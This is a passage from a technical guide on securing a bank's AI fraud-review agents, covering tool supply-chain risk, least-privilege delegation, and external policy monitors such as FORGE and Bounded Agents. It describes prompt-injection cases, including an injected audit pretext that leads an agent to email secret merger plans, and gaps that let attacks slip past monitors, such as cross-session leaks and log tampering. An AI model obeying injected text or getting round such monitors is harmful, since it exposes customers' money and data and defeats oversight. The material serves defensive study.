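The merchant-lookup tool runs on its supplier's computers, so the bank cannot inspect its code, keep it on a fixed version or put it in a sandbox. The bank can still confirm the publisher, read the tool's description, compare hashes to see whether the description has changed, and control which server the agent contacts. CrowdStrike also recommends *certificate pinning*, accepting only a known digital certificate from the server. This blocks an impostor's server but doesn't help if the supplier's own server is malicious.

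Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers and found that 370 (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name. MCP did not notify users who had already installed them. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The bank should block calls to the new host until the supplier confirms the change.

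Remote tools can also become unavailable. Padilla found that 193 of 464 servers (41.6%) were unreachable three days later. Many were probably short-lived experiments, and a paid supplier should be more stable. But the bank still needs its "unable to decide" outcome for cases that arrive during an outage.

To detect changes in hidden code, the bank can regularly send the tool test requests and compare the replies with those it recorded at admission. *ProbeID* reports that such a check reduced corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7% in an experiment with 16 tasks and servers that turned malicious. But the check caught only three of the seven real changes. Three of the four it missed had only one recorded test request, too few for the method to reject any reply. Merchant records also change for legitimate reasons, such as a new complaint, so the bank would need test shops whose details should stay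 the same.

The NSA advises using a local server for private data whenever possible. If the supplier won't provide one, the bank can write its own lookup function that calls the supplier's ordinary data service. The function would send only the shop's name and return its registration date, postcode and number of complaints, each in a fixed format. The supplier's descriptions and free text would never reach the model, and the agent could no longer use the messaging function. This is the best option for the example bank, even though the supplier could still return false numbers.

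### The cost of delayed security updates

Locking a tool to one version also preserves that version's flaws. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) identified 24 confirmed MCP vulnerabilities in public records up to February 2026, most of them critical or high in severity. Many let an attacker run commands or read files outside the intended folder. The NSA gives the example of a flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers, that allowed attackers to run their own code. The developers fixed it in version 0.14.1, but a bank that had locked an earlier version would have remained vulnerable until it approved the new one.

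The bank therefore needs a faster process for security updates than for ordinary ones, which can wait for a scheduled review. For a security update, reviewers can check just the changes to the code, with a deadline of perhaps two working days. If they need longer, the bank can switch the tool off and send its cases to the fraud team. Reviewers should look for the flaw in a public vulnerability database or confirm it with the supplier, because an attacker could label a malicious update as an urgent fix. After the update, the bank should withdraw approval of the old version so that nobody can reinstall it.

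The bank needs a current record of every installed tool version to know which tools a new flaw affects. The NSA recommends keeping this record together with each tool's patch history. How long the bank can wait to respond depends on what the tool can reach. A flaw in an isolated currency converter can wait two days for a careful review, but the bank should switch off a tool the same day if its flaw lets outsiders run commands on the server that holds customer records.

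## Limiting the permissions of each agent and tool

The bank's three new database functions can only read records, but the account they use can still delete the whole customer table. The bank has removed the functions it doesn't need, and now it has to cut the permissions of the accounts that the remaining functions use.

### The bank's permissions before and after

The settings in this table are invented.

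| Component | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Reads and edits every case file | Reads the open case and assigns its tasks, but cannot edit other agents' results |
| Retrieval agent and database functions | Share an account with the reporting team that can read, change and delete all records | Own account, read-only, for the customer and payee in the open case |
| Scoring agent and anomaly detection service | Use an administrator account that can change the alert threshold | Own account that can only request a score for the open case |
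| Investigation agent and merchant lookup | Send any text to the supplier and to merchants | Send one shop's name, receive three fixed fields and write one finding |
| Action agent and payment tool | Hold or release any waiting payment | Hold or release only the payment in the open case |
| All credentials | Never expire | Expire after 15 minutes, or earlier if the case closes |

Each agent now has its own identity, an account with a key that other systems can verify. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, calls for proof of identity on every call between agents, which makes it harder for an impostor to pose as the orchestrator. Separate identities also make it possible to trace an action to the agent that took it. Shared accounts prevent this, and AWS warns against them too.

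The read-only limit and the limit to one case should both be set in the database itself, where a faulty function cannot override them. The functions already use the case number to look up the customer, but a bug could make them return the wrong one. If the credential names the case, the database can block access to every other customer's records.

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends temporary credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes. The bank's cases take only a few minutes, so its software also cancels the credentials when a case closes. It could cancel each agent's access even sooner, when that agent finishes its part. The retrieval agent, for example, has no use for a customer's records once it has delivered its summary. *Lingering Authority* (2026), a paper on coding agents, is named for rights that remain available after the step that justified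 them. Expiry gives a thief less time to use a stolen credential, but it does little against an agent that goes wrong while its credentials are valid, because releasing a payment takes a second.

The case limit reduces exposure more. The bank's earlier estimate of $2.16 million assumed 600 releases an hour. If the action agent can release only payments in open cases, and the bank opens 60 cases an hour, the exposure falls to a tenth, $216,000. An attacker could raise this figure by making more suspicious payments, since each one opens a case.

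Permissions also tend to expand again after being limited. AWS describes teams that widen an agent's permissions after every access error without asking whether the agent should have needed access. It recommends a *permission boundary*, which sets the maximum permissions an agent can have even if its own policy later grants more. If the retrieval agent's boundary allows only reading, the agent still could not delete records after an engineer hurriedly granted it "full access" to fix an error.

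### Separating evidence from payments

The bank already used different agents to gather evidence and to move money, but their permissions did not enforce this separation. The orchestrator could rewrite the investigation agent's finding and then order a release based on the new text. Under the new permissions, each agent can write only to its own part of the case file, and the payment system rejects calls from every agent except the action agent.

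The split matters because the agents that gather evidence read text from outside the bank. If the investigation agent could also release payments, one successful prompt injection would be enough to send money to a fraudster. The software developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a similar mix of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders. The bank's investigation agent had all three because the orchestrator gave it the customer's account history. The agent now receives only the shop's name, the payment amount and the risk score.

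Even with separate accounts, the action agent will act as a confused deputy and release the payment if it receives a false finding through the proper channel, because separate accounts don't make it any better at judging evidence.

### Acting for a user and acting alone

AWS distinguishes agents that act on behalf of a user from agents triggered by a schedule, an alarm or another agent. Both cases occur at the bank, since its fraud analysts can also question the agents directly.

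Suppose a junior analyst asks the retrieval agent about a payment from a colleague's account, which bank policy doesn't allow her to open. If the agent relied only on its own permissions, it could show her the account's records anyway. The bank's software should attach her identity to the request in a signed token, and the database should return only records that both she and the agent are allowed to read.

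AWS advises against letting the agent log in as the analyst, although that would be simpler. The agent would get all her permissions for the whole session, including any unrelated to her question, and the log would no longer show whether the analyst or the agent had acted.

When the monitoring software flags a payment overnight, there is no user whose rights could limit the agents, so they should act under their own identities, with permissions limited by the alert. The software that raises the alert signs a record naming the customer, the payment and the payee, and the agents' credentials cover only what that record names. The bank should not run these cases under the fraud manager's account, which can do far more than a case requires, or under the customer's account, which can make new payments and change contact details.

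### Passing rights from one agent to another

A single policy for the whole case cannot keep the evidence agents away from the money, because, as *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) points out, such a policy cannot give two agents different authority. The bank has to set the rights again at each handover. The receiving agent should get at most

S ∩ A ∩ T

where S is the set of rights the sender holds for this case, A is the set the receiving agent may hold in any case, and T is the set the task needs. The symbol ∩ (intersection) keeps only the rights that appear in every set.

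Suppose the orchestrator asks the investigation agent to check the shop behind the €6,400 payment, and someone has forgotten to remove the old messaging right from the investigation agent's account. The sets are:

- S = {read account history, look up merchant, write finding, release payment}
- A = {read account history, look up merchant, write finding, message merchant}
- T = {look up merchant, write finding}

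The intersection of A, S and T is {look up merchant, write finding}. The investigation agent cannot release the payment because that right is missing from A, and it cannot message the merchant because that right is missing from S. Both agents have the right to read the account history, but the task doesn't need it, so T does not include it.

Suppose an injected instruction rewrites the task description so that T contains all five rights. The agent still cannot release the payment or message the merchant, but it can now read the account history, which only T had excluded. The bank should therefore take T from a fixed list of task types that no text in a case can change.

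Because an agent can pass on only permissions that it holds, the orchestrator must hold "release payment" before it can give that permission to the action agent. The bank can avoid creating an all-powerful orchestrator by separating the right to pass on a permission from the right to use it. The orchestrator can then give the action agent permission to release a payment, but the payment system will reject any release the orchestrator attempts itself.

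Ordinary software should compute the intersection, because language models tend to grant too much access. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) reports results on ClawArena-Team, a benchmark in which a main agent assigns tools and files to other agents. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 59.9% for precision in granting tool permissions and 35.4% in granting file access. Training on examples built from written procedures raised these scores to 73.3% and 59.5%. The share of tasks completed also rose, from 45.0% to 56.6%, even though permissions were tighter. After training, the model still granted too much access for a bank to rely on it.

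### Enforcing the limits with Bounded Agents

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system that narrows permissions at every handover. When a session starts, software outside the models creates a signed record that lists the permitted resources, types of action and classes of data, as well as banned combinations of actions. At each handover, the software keeps only the permissions that the sender holds and the receiver's role allows. It also adds the receiver's banned combinations to the sender's, so a handover can never add permissions or remove bans.

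The record also sets limits, such as a maximum number of handovers or irreversible actions. What earlier agents have already used counts toward the receiving agent's limits, so the orchestrator cannot reset them by delegating. A separate part of the record states the task's purpose, which someone has to declare before the session starts. Every tool call passes through a gateway that compares it with the record and blocks it if any check fails.

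Banned combinations address a weakness of the intersection rule, which is applied to one agent at a time and so misses a leak that involves two agents. A session-wide ban on reading customer records and then sending data outside would stop such a leak, but it would also stop every ordinary case, since each one involves both a database query and a merchant lookup. The bank would have to classify sending a shop's name in a fixed format and sending free text as different types of action, then ban only sending free text after reading customer records.

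The timing of a ban also matters. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tried removing one permission from each dangerous pair before the task began. The removal was based only on a department's general permissions, and it blocked 57 legitimate tasks, 56 of which would never have used both permissions. Muruaga's gateway avoids this problem by checking each call against the actions already taken.

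Muruaga proves two properties of the design. The damage within an agent's reach never increases from one handover to the next, and no sequence of permitted calls can produce a prohibited outcome. The proofs depend on several assumptions:

- The attacker cannot compromise the gateway, the signing keys, the policy software or the log.
- The list of banned combinations covers every outcome the bank wants to prevent, and it doesn't change during a session.
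- The gateway checks calls one at a time, even when agents work in parallel.

The first property also offers little protection if the session starts with permissions that are too broad, because it allows them to stay the same at every handover.

The tests assumed that the attacker had already fooled the model. In the public benchmark InjecAgent, Muruaga checked whether the gateway would block the attacker's call. In AgentDojo, another benchmark, the test software inserted the harmful call after the agent's first legitimate one. The table shows results from InjecAgent and AgentDojo's banking tasks.

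| Benchmark | Attack | Success without the system | Success with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | Causing direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo banking | Sending money to the attacker | 75.0% | 0% |
| AgentDojo banking | Changing a scheduled payment | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| AgentDojo banking | Changing the user's password | 87.5% | 0% |

The system also gave the expected answer in all 99 of Muruaga's own delegation scenarios, which involved two to eight handovers. The InjecAgent results depended heavily on the list of bans being complete. When Muruaga removed a single pair from the list, the success rate of data-stealing attacks rose from 0% to 39.9%.

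The 60.4% figure matters most for the example bank. These attacks needed only one action, which the agent was allowed to take. The false "all clear" works the same way, because the action agent releases the payment it was assigned, through the tool it was given. Bounded Agents would therefore probably not have stopped the €6,400 release.

The protection also reduced the number of tasks completed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 68.8% of the banking tasks without the system. This fell to 50.0% when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and to 58.8% when the test simulated a person giving approval. Most of the checks' delay will come from the network, since the authorisation software took less than a quarter of a millisecond for 99% of calls on an idle laptop. All the benchmarks were synthetic, and Muruaga reports no use in a live system.

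Muruaga's threat model assumes that the attacker controls only one component, such as an agent, a tool server or the orchestrator. Muruaga argues that both proofs still hold within a session if the attacker controls two or more, because the gateway checks every call, whichever component makes it. But the attacker then has the combined rights of those components. For instance, an attacker who controls the orchestrator and the action agent could release the payment in every open case without a false merchant record.

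The proofs do not cover attacks spread across sessions. In one test, an attacker read data in one session and sent it out in another, and the gateway allowed this because it keeps a separate history for each session. If the bank treated each case as a session, a compromised retrieval agent could hide a customer's details in a shared note about a merchant. A compromised investigation agent could then send those details out while working on a different case.

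### When nobody knows the minimum in advance

These limits assume that someone can specify what a task needs. Agents are useful partly because they work out their own steps, and *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for secure communication between agents, states that nobody can calculate the authorisation needs of such workflows in advance. Its design uses signed credentials whose permissions can only narrow as agents pass them on, but someone still has to decide what the original credential should allow.

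Even for a known task, there may be no single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. For about 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft 365 data, at least two permission sets were each sufficient, and neither contained the other. The figure for Google's services was 3.2%.

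In one of Xu's examples, the task is to read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. Either of two permissions is enough. One covers 286 operations, some of which change data, while the other is read-only but covers 565 operations across 27 services. A company that mainly fears sabotage would choose the read-only permission, and one that mainly fears leaks might choose the narrower one. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so the percentages don't show how often real agents face this choice.

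The objection applies less to the example bank than to a general office assistant. The bank's cases follow the same few steps, and it writes its own database functions, so it can create a permission that fits each step. But the retrieval agent sometimes needs unusual records, and the bank cannot redesign the permissions of every service it buys.

For these cases, the bank can grant temporary rights for the task at hand. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to tie permissions to the current task rather than to the agent's lasting identity. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, propose a way to do this when the task is not known beforehand. In their design, a language model suggests a short-lived set of rights, and a program with fixed rules checks it before any action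 takes effect. For example, the bank's retrieval agent might request two years of history for one customer. The program would check that the customer belongs to the open case and that bank policy allows the longer period, then grant access for a few minutes.

Noyan studied task-specific permissions using 600 tasks from an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions. A small language model read each task description and predicted which permissions the task needed, and the agent received only those that its department was also allowed to have. Noyan weighted each permission by its risk and compared the result with granting every permission. On the 100 tasks set aside for testing, department limits alone removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted permissions, and adding the predictions raised this to 84.4%.

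However, 23% of the test tasks lost at least one permission they needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that the system would be fit for use only if this figure was below 10% and its predictions were precise enough. No configuration met both conditions. At the bank's 60 cases an hour, the same failure rate would leave about 14 cases an hour without a permission they needed. An attacker who can alter the task description can also make the model grant excessive permissions. The bank does better to use its fixed list of task types and predict permissions only for requests that the list doesn't cover.

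### Permissions learned from observed use

The bank could also watch what its agents do and base their permissions on that. AWS offers a tool that drafts policies from a customer's access logs. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) goes further and learns which inputs an agent may give each tool and in what order it may call them.

AgentGuardian starts with a trial period in which people use the agent normally while software records its tool calls. The software uses these records to build a map of permitted call sequences. For example, if the agent always listed the files in a folder before reading one, reading a file first is a violation. The software also groups similar inputs and turns each group into a text pattern, with limits on features such as length and time of day. After the trial period, it checks each call against the map and the patterns. A violation raises an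 alert and interrupts the agent.

Abaev and colleagues tested this on two multi-agent systems, a research assistant and an IT support system. For each system, AgentGuardian learned from 60 normal requests and was then tested on 40 new normal requests and 10 that broke the rules. The table gives the results.

| Application | Violations missed | Normal requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Research assistant | 0 of 10 | 5 of 40 |
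| IT support | 2 of 10 | 3 of 40 |
| Total | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

In six further cases, AgentGuardian stopped a normal request because the model had made a mistake, such as inventing a file name. Abaev and colleagues count these separately from the wrongly rejected requests.

The test included only 20 violations, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 32%. Some of the violations were also crude, such as an email address with two @ signs, so the test provides little evidence about careful attackers. A learned rule can also be wrong without anyone noticing. Abaev and colleagues describe one published policy as limiting an agent to text files in two folders, but the last part of the printed pattern accepts any text file whose path contains no spaces.

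A more basic problem is that the method treats whatever happens in the trial period as legitimate. If the merchant-lookup tool already requested customers' account histories during the trial, AgentGuardian would learn to treat sending them as normal. The same can happen without an attacker if an agent reads more than it needs. *From Procedures to Permissions* raises this problem for learning from logs in general, because logs record what an agent accessed, which may be more than the task required.

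Learned rules can also leave out rare but legitimate cases. Suppose one case in 500 involves a customer whose relative manages the account under a power of attorney, so the retrieval agent has to read a second profile. If the trial period covers 200 cases, the chance that it includes none of these is (499/500)²⁰⁰, or about 67%. The bank would then wrongly block about three such cases a day at its usual rate of 60 cases an hour. A trial of 2,000 cases would reduce the chance to about 2%, but give an attacker more time to get bad behaviour into the record.

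Abaev and colleagues suggest excluding rare inputs from the learned rules or having staff review them. Automatic exclusion would remove an attack that occurred once, but also the power-of-attorney case. Someone who knows the bank's procedures has to review these inputs, because the two can't be told apart by how often they occur.

The bank should base each agent's permissions on its written procedures for fraud investigations and use the logs mainly to find permissions that no agent uses. Before removing an unused permission, someone should check that it isn't needed for a rare case. A blocked request should never widen an agent's permissions automatically. The bank can record the case as "unable to decide" and send it to the fraud team while the engineers find out whether the agent had a legitimate need for the access or was following somebody else's instructions.

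## Checking each action outside the language model

The bank's action agent can now release only the payment in the open case. The bank can still lose €6,400, because the false merchant record arrives in a case where the agent may release money. To prevent this, the bank needs software that checks each proposed release and its supporting evidence before the money moves.

Under complete mediation, this software (the policy monitor) checks every request to the payment system, even if the same agent passed the same check a minute earlier. The underlying design is called a *reference monitor*, and it stands between an untrusted program, here the bank's agent, and a protected resource. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, credit the design to a 1972 report for the US Air Force and a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder.

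### Why an instruction in a prompt is not an access control

An access control blocks a forbidden request however the requester words it. Adding an instruction to the action agent's prompt, such as "Never release a payment on the word of a single supplier," would be easier, and the model would probably follow it most of the time. But an attacker's text can also enter the model's input and lead the model to disregard the instruction.

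Palumbo and colleagues compared prompt instructions with an external monitor. They instructed a GPT-4.1-mini agent not to leak confidential data, then had it summarise an external document and email the summary. The document contained an injected instruction that presented the leak as part of a mandatory compliance audit. In all five trials, the agent emailed top-secret merger plans to the attacker. The researchers then put a monitor between the agent and its tools and tried three policy settings. No attack succeeded under any of them, and the agent still completed a harmless version of the task every time. Five trials of one pretext on a small, older model can't show how often such prompts fail in general.

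Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, found the same weakness in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. OpenClaw keeps the agent's behavioural limits in a text file and adds them to the prompt at every model call, so a well-written injection can override them. Ge recommends hard-coded permission checks at the point where the agent calls a tool.

The bank should still put its rules in the prompt so that the agent proposes fewer actions that the monitor has to refuse.

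### One release, step by step

Suppose the action agent proposes to release the €6,400 payment to the online electronics shop.

1. The monitor intercepts the call. The payment system accepts releases only from the monitor, so the agent has no other route to the money.
2. The monitor identifies the agent and the case from the signed credential that comes with the call. It ignores any text claiming that the orchestrator or a manager has approved the release.
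3. It checks the arguments. The call contains only a payment number, and the monitor reads the amount and the payee's account from the payment system. It also confirms that the payment belongs to this case and is still waiting.
4. It checks where the evidence came from. The bank's software labels every tool reply with its source on arrival, and here the only record in the shop's favour came from the merchant-lookup supplier.
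5. It consults earlier actions, both in this case and on the same payee's account.
6. It applies the bank's policies and allows the release, refuses it or sends it to a person.

The monitor refuses this release because the evidence is insufficient. It returns a short reason, "second source needed", to the orchestrator, and the payment stays in the queue. If the agents can't find another source, they close the case as "unable to decide" and the fraud team takes over.

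When the monitor allows a release, its approval should work only once, for a fixed amount to a fixed account. Otherwise, someone could change the account between the check and the transfer, or an automatic retry could pay the shop twice. Holds should also go through the monitor, with a cap on their number per hour.

### Three policies for the bank

The thresholds in these policies are invented. If two policies disagree, a refusal overrides everything else, and a referral to a person overrides permission.

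The value limit sends a release to a person if it would bring the total paid to one account above €5,000 in 24 hours.

```
on release(payment):
    total = payment.amount + released_to(payment.account, last 24 hours)
    if total > €5,000:
        send to a person
```

The policy uses a running total because a fraudster could otherwise split €6,400 into two payments of €3,200. It also caps the bank's exposure, which had no limit while the payment tool accepted any amount. At 60 cases an hour, an agent that goes wrong for four hours can release at most €1.2 million (240 cases × €5,000) without human involvement. A limit of €1,000 would cut that to €240,000, but staff would have to review many more genuine payments.

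The next policy bans releases that rest on a single third-party tool.

```
on release(payment):
    owners = owners of the records in this case that confirm the payee
    if owners is empty, or owners is one outside company:
        refuse
```

Ordinary software decides whether a record confirms a payee. The supplier's record might count if the shop registered over a year ago and has fewer than five complaints. The bank's own payee summary might count if at least 20 customers have paid the shop and none has disputed the payment. The policy counts owners because two tools that resell the same database would repeat the same mistake. The policy also delays honest payments to new shops, because the bank has no history for them and would have to check another source, such as a company register.

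The third policy bans changing a payee's details and releasing the payment in the same case.

```
on release(payment):
    if payee_details_changed(payment.case):
        refuse

on change_payee_details(payment):
    if released(payment.case):
        refuse
```

### How permitted actions combine into fraud

This last policy matters once the bank gives the action agent another function that corrects the payee's account number on a waiting payment. The function has a legitimate use because customers mistype account numbers and firms change banks.

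Suppose a customer pays €1,900 to a roofing firm that has traded for twelve years. The monitoring software flags the payment because the customer has never paid this firm before. A fraudster who has seen the invoice writes to the bank in the firm's name, claiming that it has changed banks and giving a new account number. The bank's mail software files the message with the case. The orchestrator reads it and has the action agent change the account number to the new one and then release the payment.

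Both actions are within the agent's permissions. The amount is below the value limit, and the supplier's record and the bank's history both confirm the roofing firm. These records are accurate, but they describe the firm and its old account, and the money is going to the fraudster's account. Only a policy that checks the two actions together can stop this. Under the third policy, the monitor blocks the release, and someone at the bank can call the firm on a number the bank already has.

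The pseudocode doesn't stop a fraudster who gets the account number changed in one case and the payment released in another. Muruaga's gateway had the same weakness with attacks spread across sessions. The bank can close most of this gap by storing the history under the payee as well as the case, and refusing any release within, say, seven days of a change. It also has to process calls about the same payee one at a time. Otherwise, the monitor could check a change and a release that arrive together before recording either, and allow both.

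### Formal policies and the origin of data

Palumbo and colleagues built a monitor called FORGE that can enforce rules like these. Engineers write its policies in Datalog, a database language in which each rule derives new facts from known ones. A Datalog version of the ban on single-source releases could look like this:

```
FromSupplier(x) :- SupplierReply(x).
FromSupplier(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), FromSupplier(y).
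Deny(a) :- Release(a), FromSupplier(a), not SecondSource(a).
```

The sign ":-" means "if". The first line labels every reply from the supplier. The second line extends the label to anything that depends on a labelled item, so the label passes from the supplier's reply to the release through any number of handovers. The last line blocks a labelled release that has no second source.

FORGE takes the dependencies from an *event graph*, which records every message, tool call and tool reply and links each one to the earlier events that may have influenced it. When a model writes a message, FORGE links it to every message in the model's input, because nobody can tell which of them influenced it. This can cause unnecessary refusals, but leaving out a link can let an attack through.

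Because of this caution, the graph detects the supplier's influence well but is bad at counting the sources that support a release. It would link the finding to the bank's own records even if those records contradicted the finding, so the bank needs separate software to read the records and establish the fact "SecondSource".

Datalog also treats any fact it cannot derive as false. If the record of the second source is lost, the result is a refusal, which is safe. But losing the record of a change to payee details is dangerous, because the ban on changed details would then let the release through.

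Before an action runs, FORGE waits until the graph contains everything that led to it, then evaluates the policy. If any rule derives a denial, FORGE blocks the action and returns an explanation, and the agent can try something else.

If the policy derives a denial for an action, that action never runs, whatever the model does. This guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor, the facts given to the policy accurately describe what happened, and attackers cannot tamper with the monitor or the software that records events. Palumbo and colleagues report that code writing directly to a network connection can bypass their system, FORGE, and that a function starting several tasks at once may send messages before the graph includes them.

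### FORGE's results and costs

In the largest security test, Palumbo and colleagues ran a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, the benchmark Muruaga also used. They ran 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacks five times for each defence. The attacks were all of one fixed type, with instructions hidden in tool replies. In the results below, every defence also repeated the user's original request after each batch of tool replies. Without that reminder or any other defence, 25.2% of attacks succeeded.

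| Defence added to the reminder | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Tool filter | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE with the FIDES policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE with its own data-origin policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

FIDES, a stricter policy from earlier research, blocks consequential actions once the agent's input contains untrusted text. At the bank, this would stop nearly every release, because every case includes a merchant record from outside. FORGE's policy checks whether the user asked for the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source, so it permits some actions after the agent has read untrusted text. Even so, the agent completed about a quarter fewer harmless tasks under this policy than with the reminder alone.

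With the tool filter, a language model reads the user's request and selects the tools that the agent may use. The filter stopped most of the attacks, with a smaller drop in completed tasks. But it would do little to protect the bank's action agent, because the attacker needs the same release function that the agent needs for its task.

Some of the attacks counted as successful under FORGE were only attempts, because the monitor had blocked every harmful call. After Palumbo and colleagues reclassified these, the attack success rate for the data-origin policy fell to 0.2%. The remaining successes involved the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check in this test. The bank has the same gap if it monitors payments but not the written findings its fraud team reads.

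Enforcement sometimes increased the number of completed tasks. On τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service cases with detailed company rules, the average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a shop. The refusals apparently helped agents correct their mistakes, since the gains were largest in the tasks where FORGE had blocked an action. In the airline cases, GPT-5.2 improved from 63.0% to 77.5%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

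The test closest to the bank's design used MALADE, a system in which several agents look for links between drugs and health problems. Its rules required an agent to get a supervisor's approval before reading US drug-label data, and the approval did not carry over to the agent's next session. Agents broke the rules 40 times in 15 trials without FORGE, but never with FORGE, when they still reached the right answer in every trial. Mean running time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds and mean cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents, mainly because blocked agents had to get approval and try again.

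The check itself is fast, with a median wait of 0.72 milliseconds on the airline tasks when 32 agents were running at once. Retries and longer routes to an answer take more time than the check. On AgentDojo, the data-origin policy raised the median running time by about 6%, but the mean rose by 30%, from 5.93 to 7.70 seconds, so a minority of runs must have become much slower.

These are good results for a monitor, but they come from one fixed attack on an old model, with policies the researchers wrote for each test. An attacker who knew the bank's policies would look for an action they permit.

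### Using another model as the judge

Some tasks are too varied for rules like these. One layer of Ge's Layered Governance Architecture uses a second language model to judge whether each tool call fits the original task. The other three layers isolate the agents' code from the rest of the computer, restrict agents to short-lived permissions and signed messages, and record every tool call in a log that nobody can rewrite.

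Ge tested the judging layer on 1,081 sample tool calls, written in Chinese and machine-translated into English. Five language models each caught between 93.0% and 98.5% of the malicious calls caused by prompt injection or poisoned documents. The judges that did not block too indiscriminately caught a smaller share of malicious plugins, between 75% and 94%. Simpler text classifiers caught fewer than 10% of the injection and document attacks.

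False alarms are the main problem. Qwen2.5-14B, which Ge considers the best-balanced of the local models, caught about 98% of attacks but also blocked roughly 10% to 20% of legitimate calls. Suppose 100 of 10,000 calls are malicious. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the judge would correctly block 98 calls and wrongly block 990, so only 9% of its blocks would be right. Ge reports 22.7% for the best local judge, also assuming that 1% of calls are malicious, but that still means more than three false alarms for each attack blocked.

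When GPT-4o-mini reviewed a smaller local model's decisions, false alarms fell to between 1.9% and 6.7%, and the pair caught about 92% of attacks. If the bank checked one release per case, it would wrongly block about one to four genuine releases an hour. In a trial of all four layers on 100 samples, the system caught 96% of attacks with a median delay of about 980 milliseconds. The three layers without a judge accounted for only 18 milliseconds of that delay.

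A judge model can also be fooled. Ge assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the judge and doesn't adapt to it, which favours the defence. A false "all clear" might get past the judge without any attack on it, because releasing a payment after a favourable finding fits the task. The bank can use a judge's objection as an additional reason to stop an action, for example when the investigation agent makes an unusual request, but it should not let the judge overrule a refusal by the policy monitor.

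### The Agent Control Standard

FORGE needs a separate connection to each framework for building agents, so a bank that changes frameworks has to rebuild its interception points. The Agent Control Standard (ACS), co-created by Michael Bargury of Zenity, is meant to make those points the same across frameworks. The project launched in May as open-source software, and OWASP announced in September 2026 that it had received the standard as a donation.

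The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes the *hooks* that an agent platform must provide and how safety policies use them. A hook is a point where the platform pauses the agent and passes the proposed step to separate policy software, which allows, denies or modifies it. According to the standard's launch announcement, hooks fire when an agent receives input, calls a tool, moves from planning to execution, stores a memory, runs code or calls another agent.

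The standard also has a tracing layer, which adds details about agents to two existing log formats, OpenTelemetry and OCSF, so that investigators can follow an action across systems. Its inspection layer produces an "Agent Bill of Materials", a list of an agent's components that updates when they change. The bank could use this list to keep its inventory of tools up to date.

OWASP's *Agent Observability Standard*, an unfinished document with the same three-part structure, gives an example of a modified step. An agent requests every column of a customer table, and the policy software rewrites the query to return only the names and ID numbers of up to 100 customers. Rewriting helps limit the data an agent receives, but the bank should not use it on payments, because a release with a different amount or account is a different payment.

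ACS does not supply the bank's policies, so a hook gives no protection until someone writes a rule for it. The roadmap in a public copy of the Agent Control Standard repository lists version 0.1 as a preview and puts support for denying and modifying steps within MCP and A2A in version 3. For now, the bank would have to enforce refusals in its own software. Engineers should check which "ACS" a supplier means, since Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* has the same abbreviation and a similar purpose.

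### Where a monitor can fail

A monitor enforces a policy even when the policy is wrong. Suppose an engineer writes the value limit so that it adds up payments by shop name instead of account number. A fraudster could register five shops that share one account and receive almost €25,000 in a day without triggering a review. Palumbo and colleagues point out that engineers can check Datalog policies for contradictions and redundant rules before using them, but those checks would not find this mistake because the faulty rule is consistent.

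Language models can translate written procedures into Datalog, but they may leave out a condition or invent one. Palumbo and colleagues therefore recommend checking that each requirement has at least one rule and that each rule has a basis in the requirements. Someone who knows the bank's fraud procedures should do this, since an engineer may not notice a missing condition.

The monitor is also a valuable target, because anyone who controls it can release every waiting payment. It should run on a separate computer under its own account, and no agent should be able to change its code, its policies or the log it uses as evidence. Ge found that OpenClaw stored its logs in an ordinary folder, where a compromised agent could overwrite or delete them. At the bank, an agent with that access could erase the record of a changed account number and then pass the check on releasing the payment.

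The bank must also decide what happens when the monitor breaks down. BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, a draft for the banking industry, uses a "fail-closed" gate, which rejects any action that has not passed the checks. This is the right choice for releases, since staff can process a backlog but may never recover a fraudulent transfer. However, an outage stops all automatic releases, and at 60 cases an hour, two hours could leave 120 payments waiting. Engineers will be tempted to build an emergency bypass, which attackers could also use.

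False data is the hardest problem because a request based on it can satisfy a correct policy. In BIAN's sample code for approving a $4,200 invoice, the program requesting approval supplies both the reason, "Vendor verified, within delegated limit", and the uncertainty score, 0.08. If the bank's monitor relied on such fields, an agent with a false finding could approve its own request to release a payment. The monitor has to read the vendor's records itself, though those may also be misleading.

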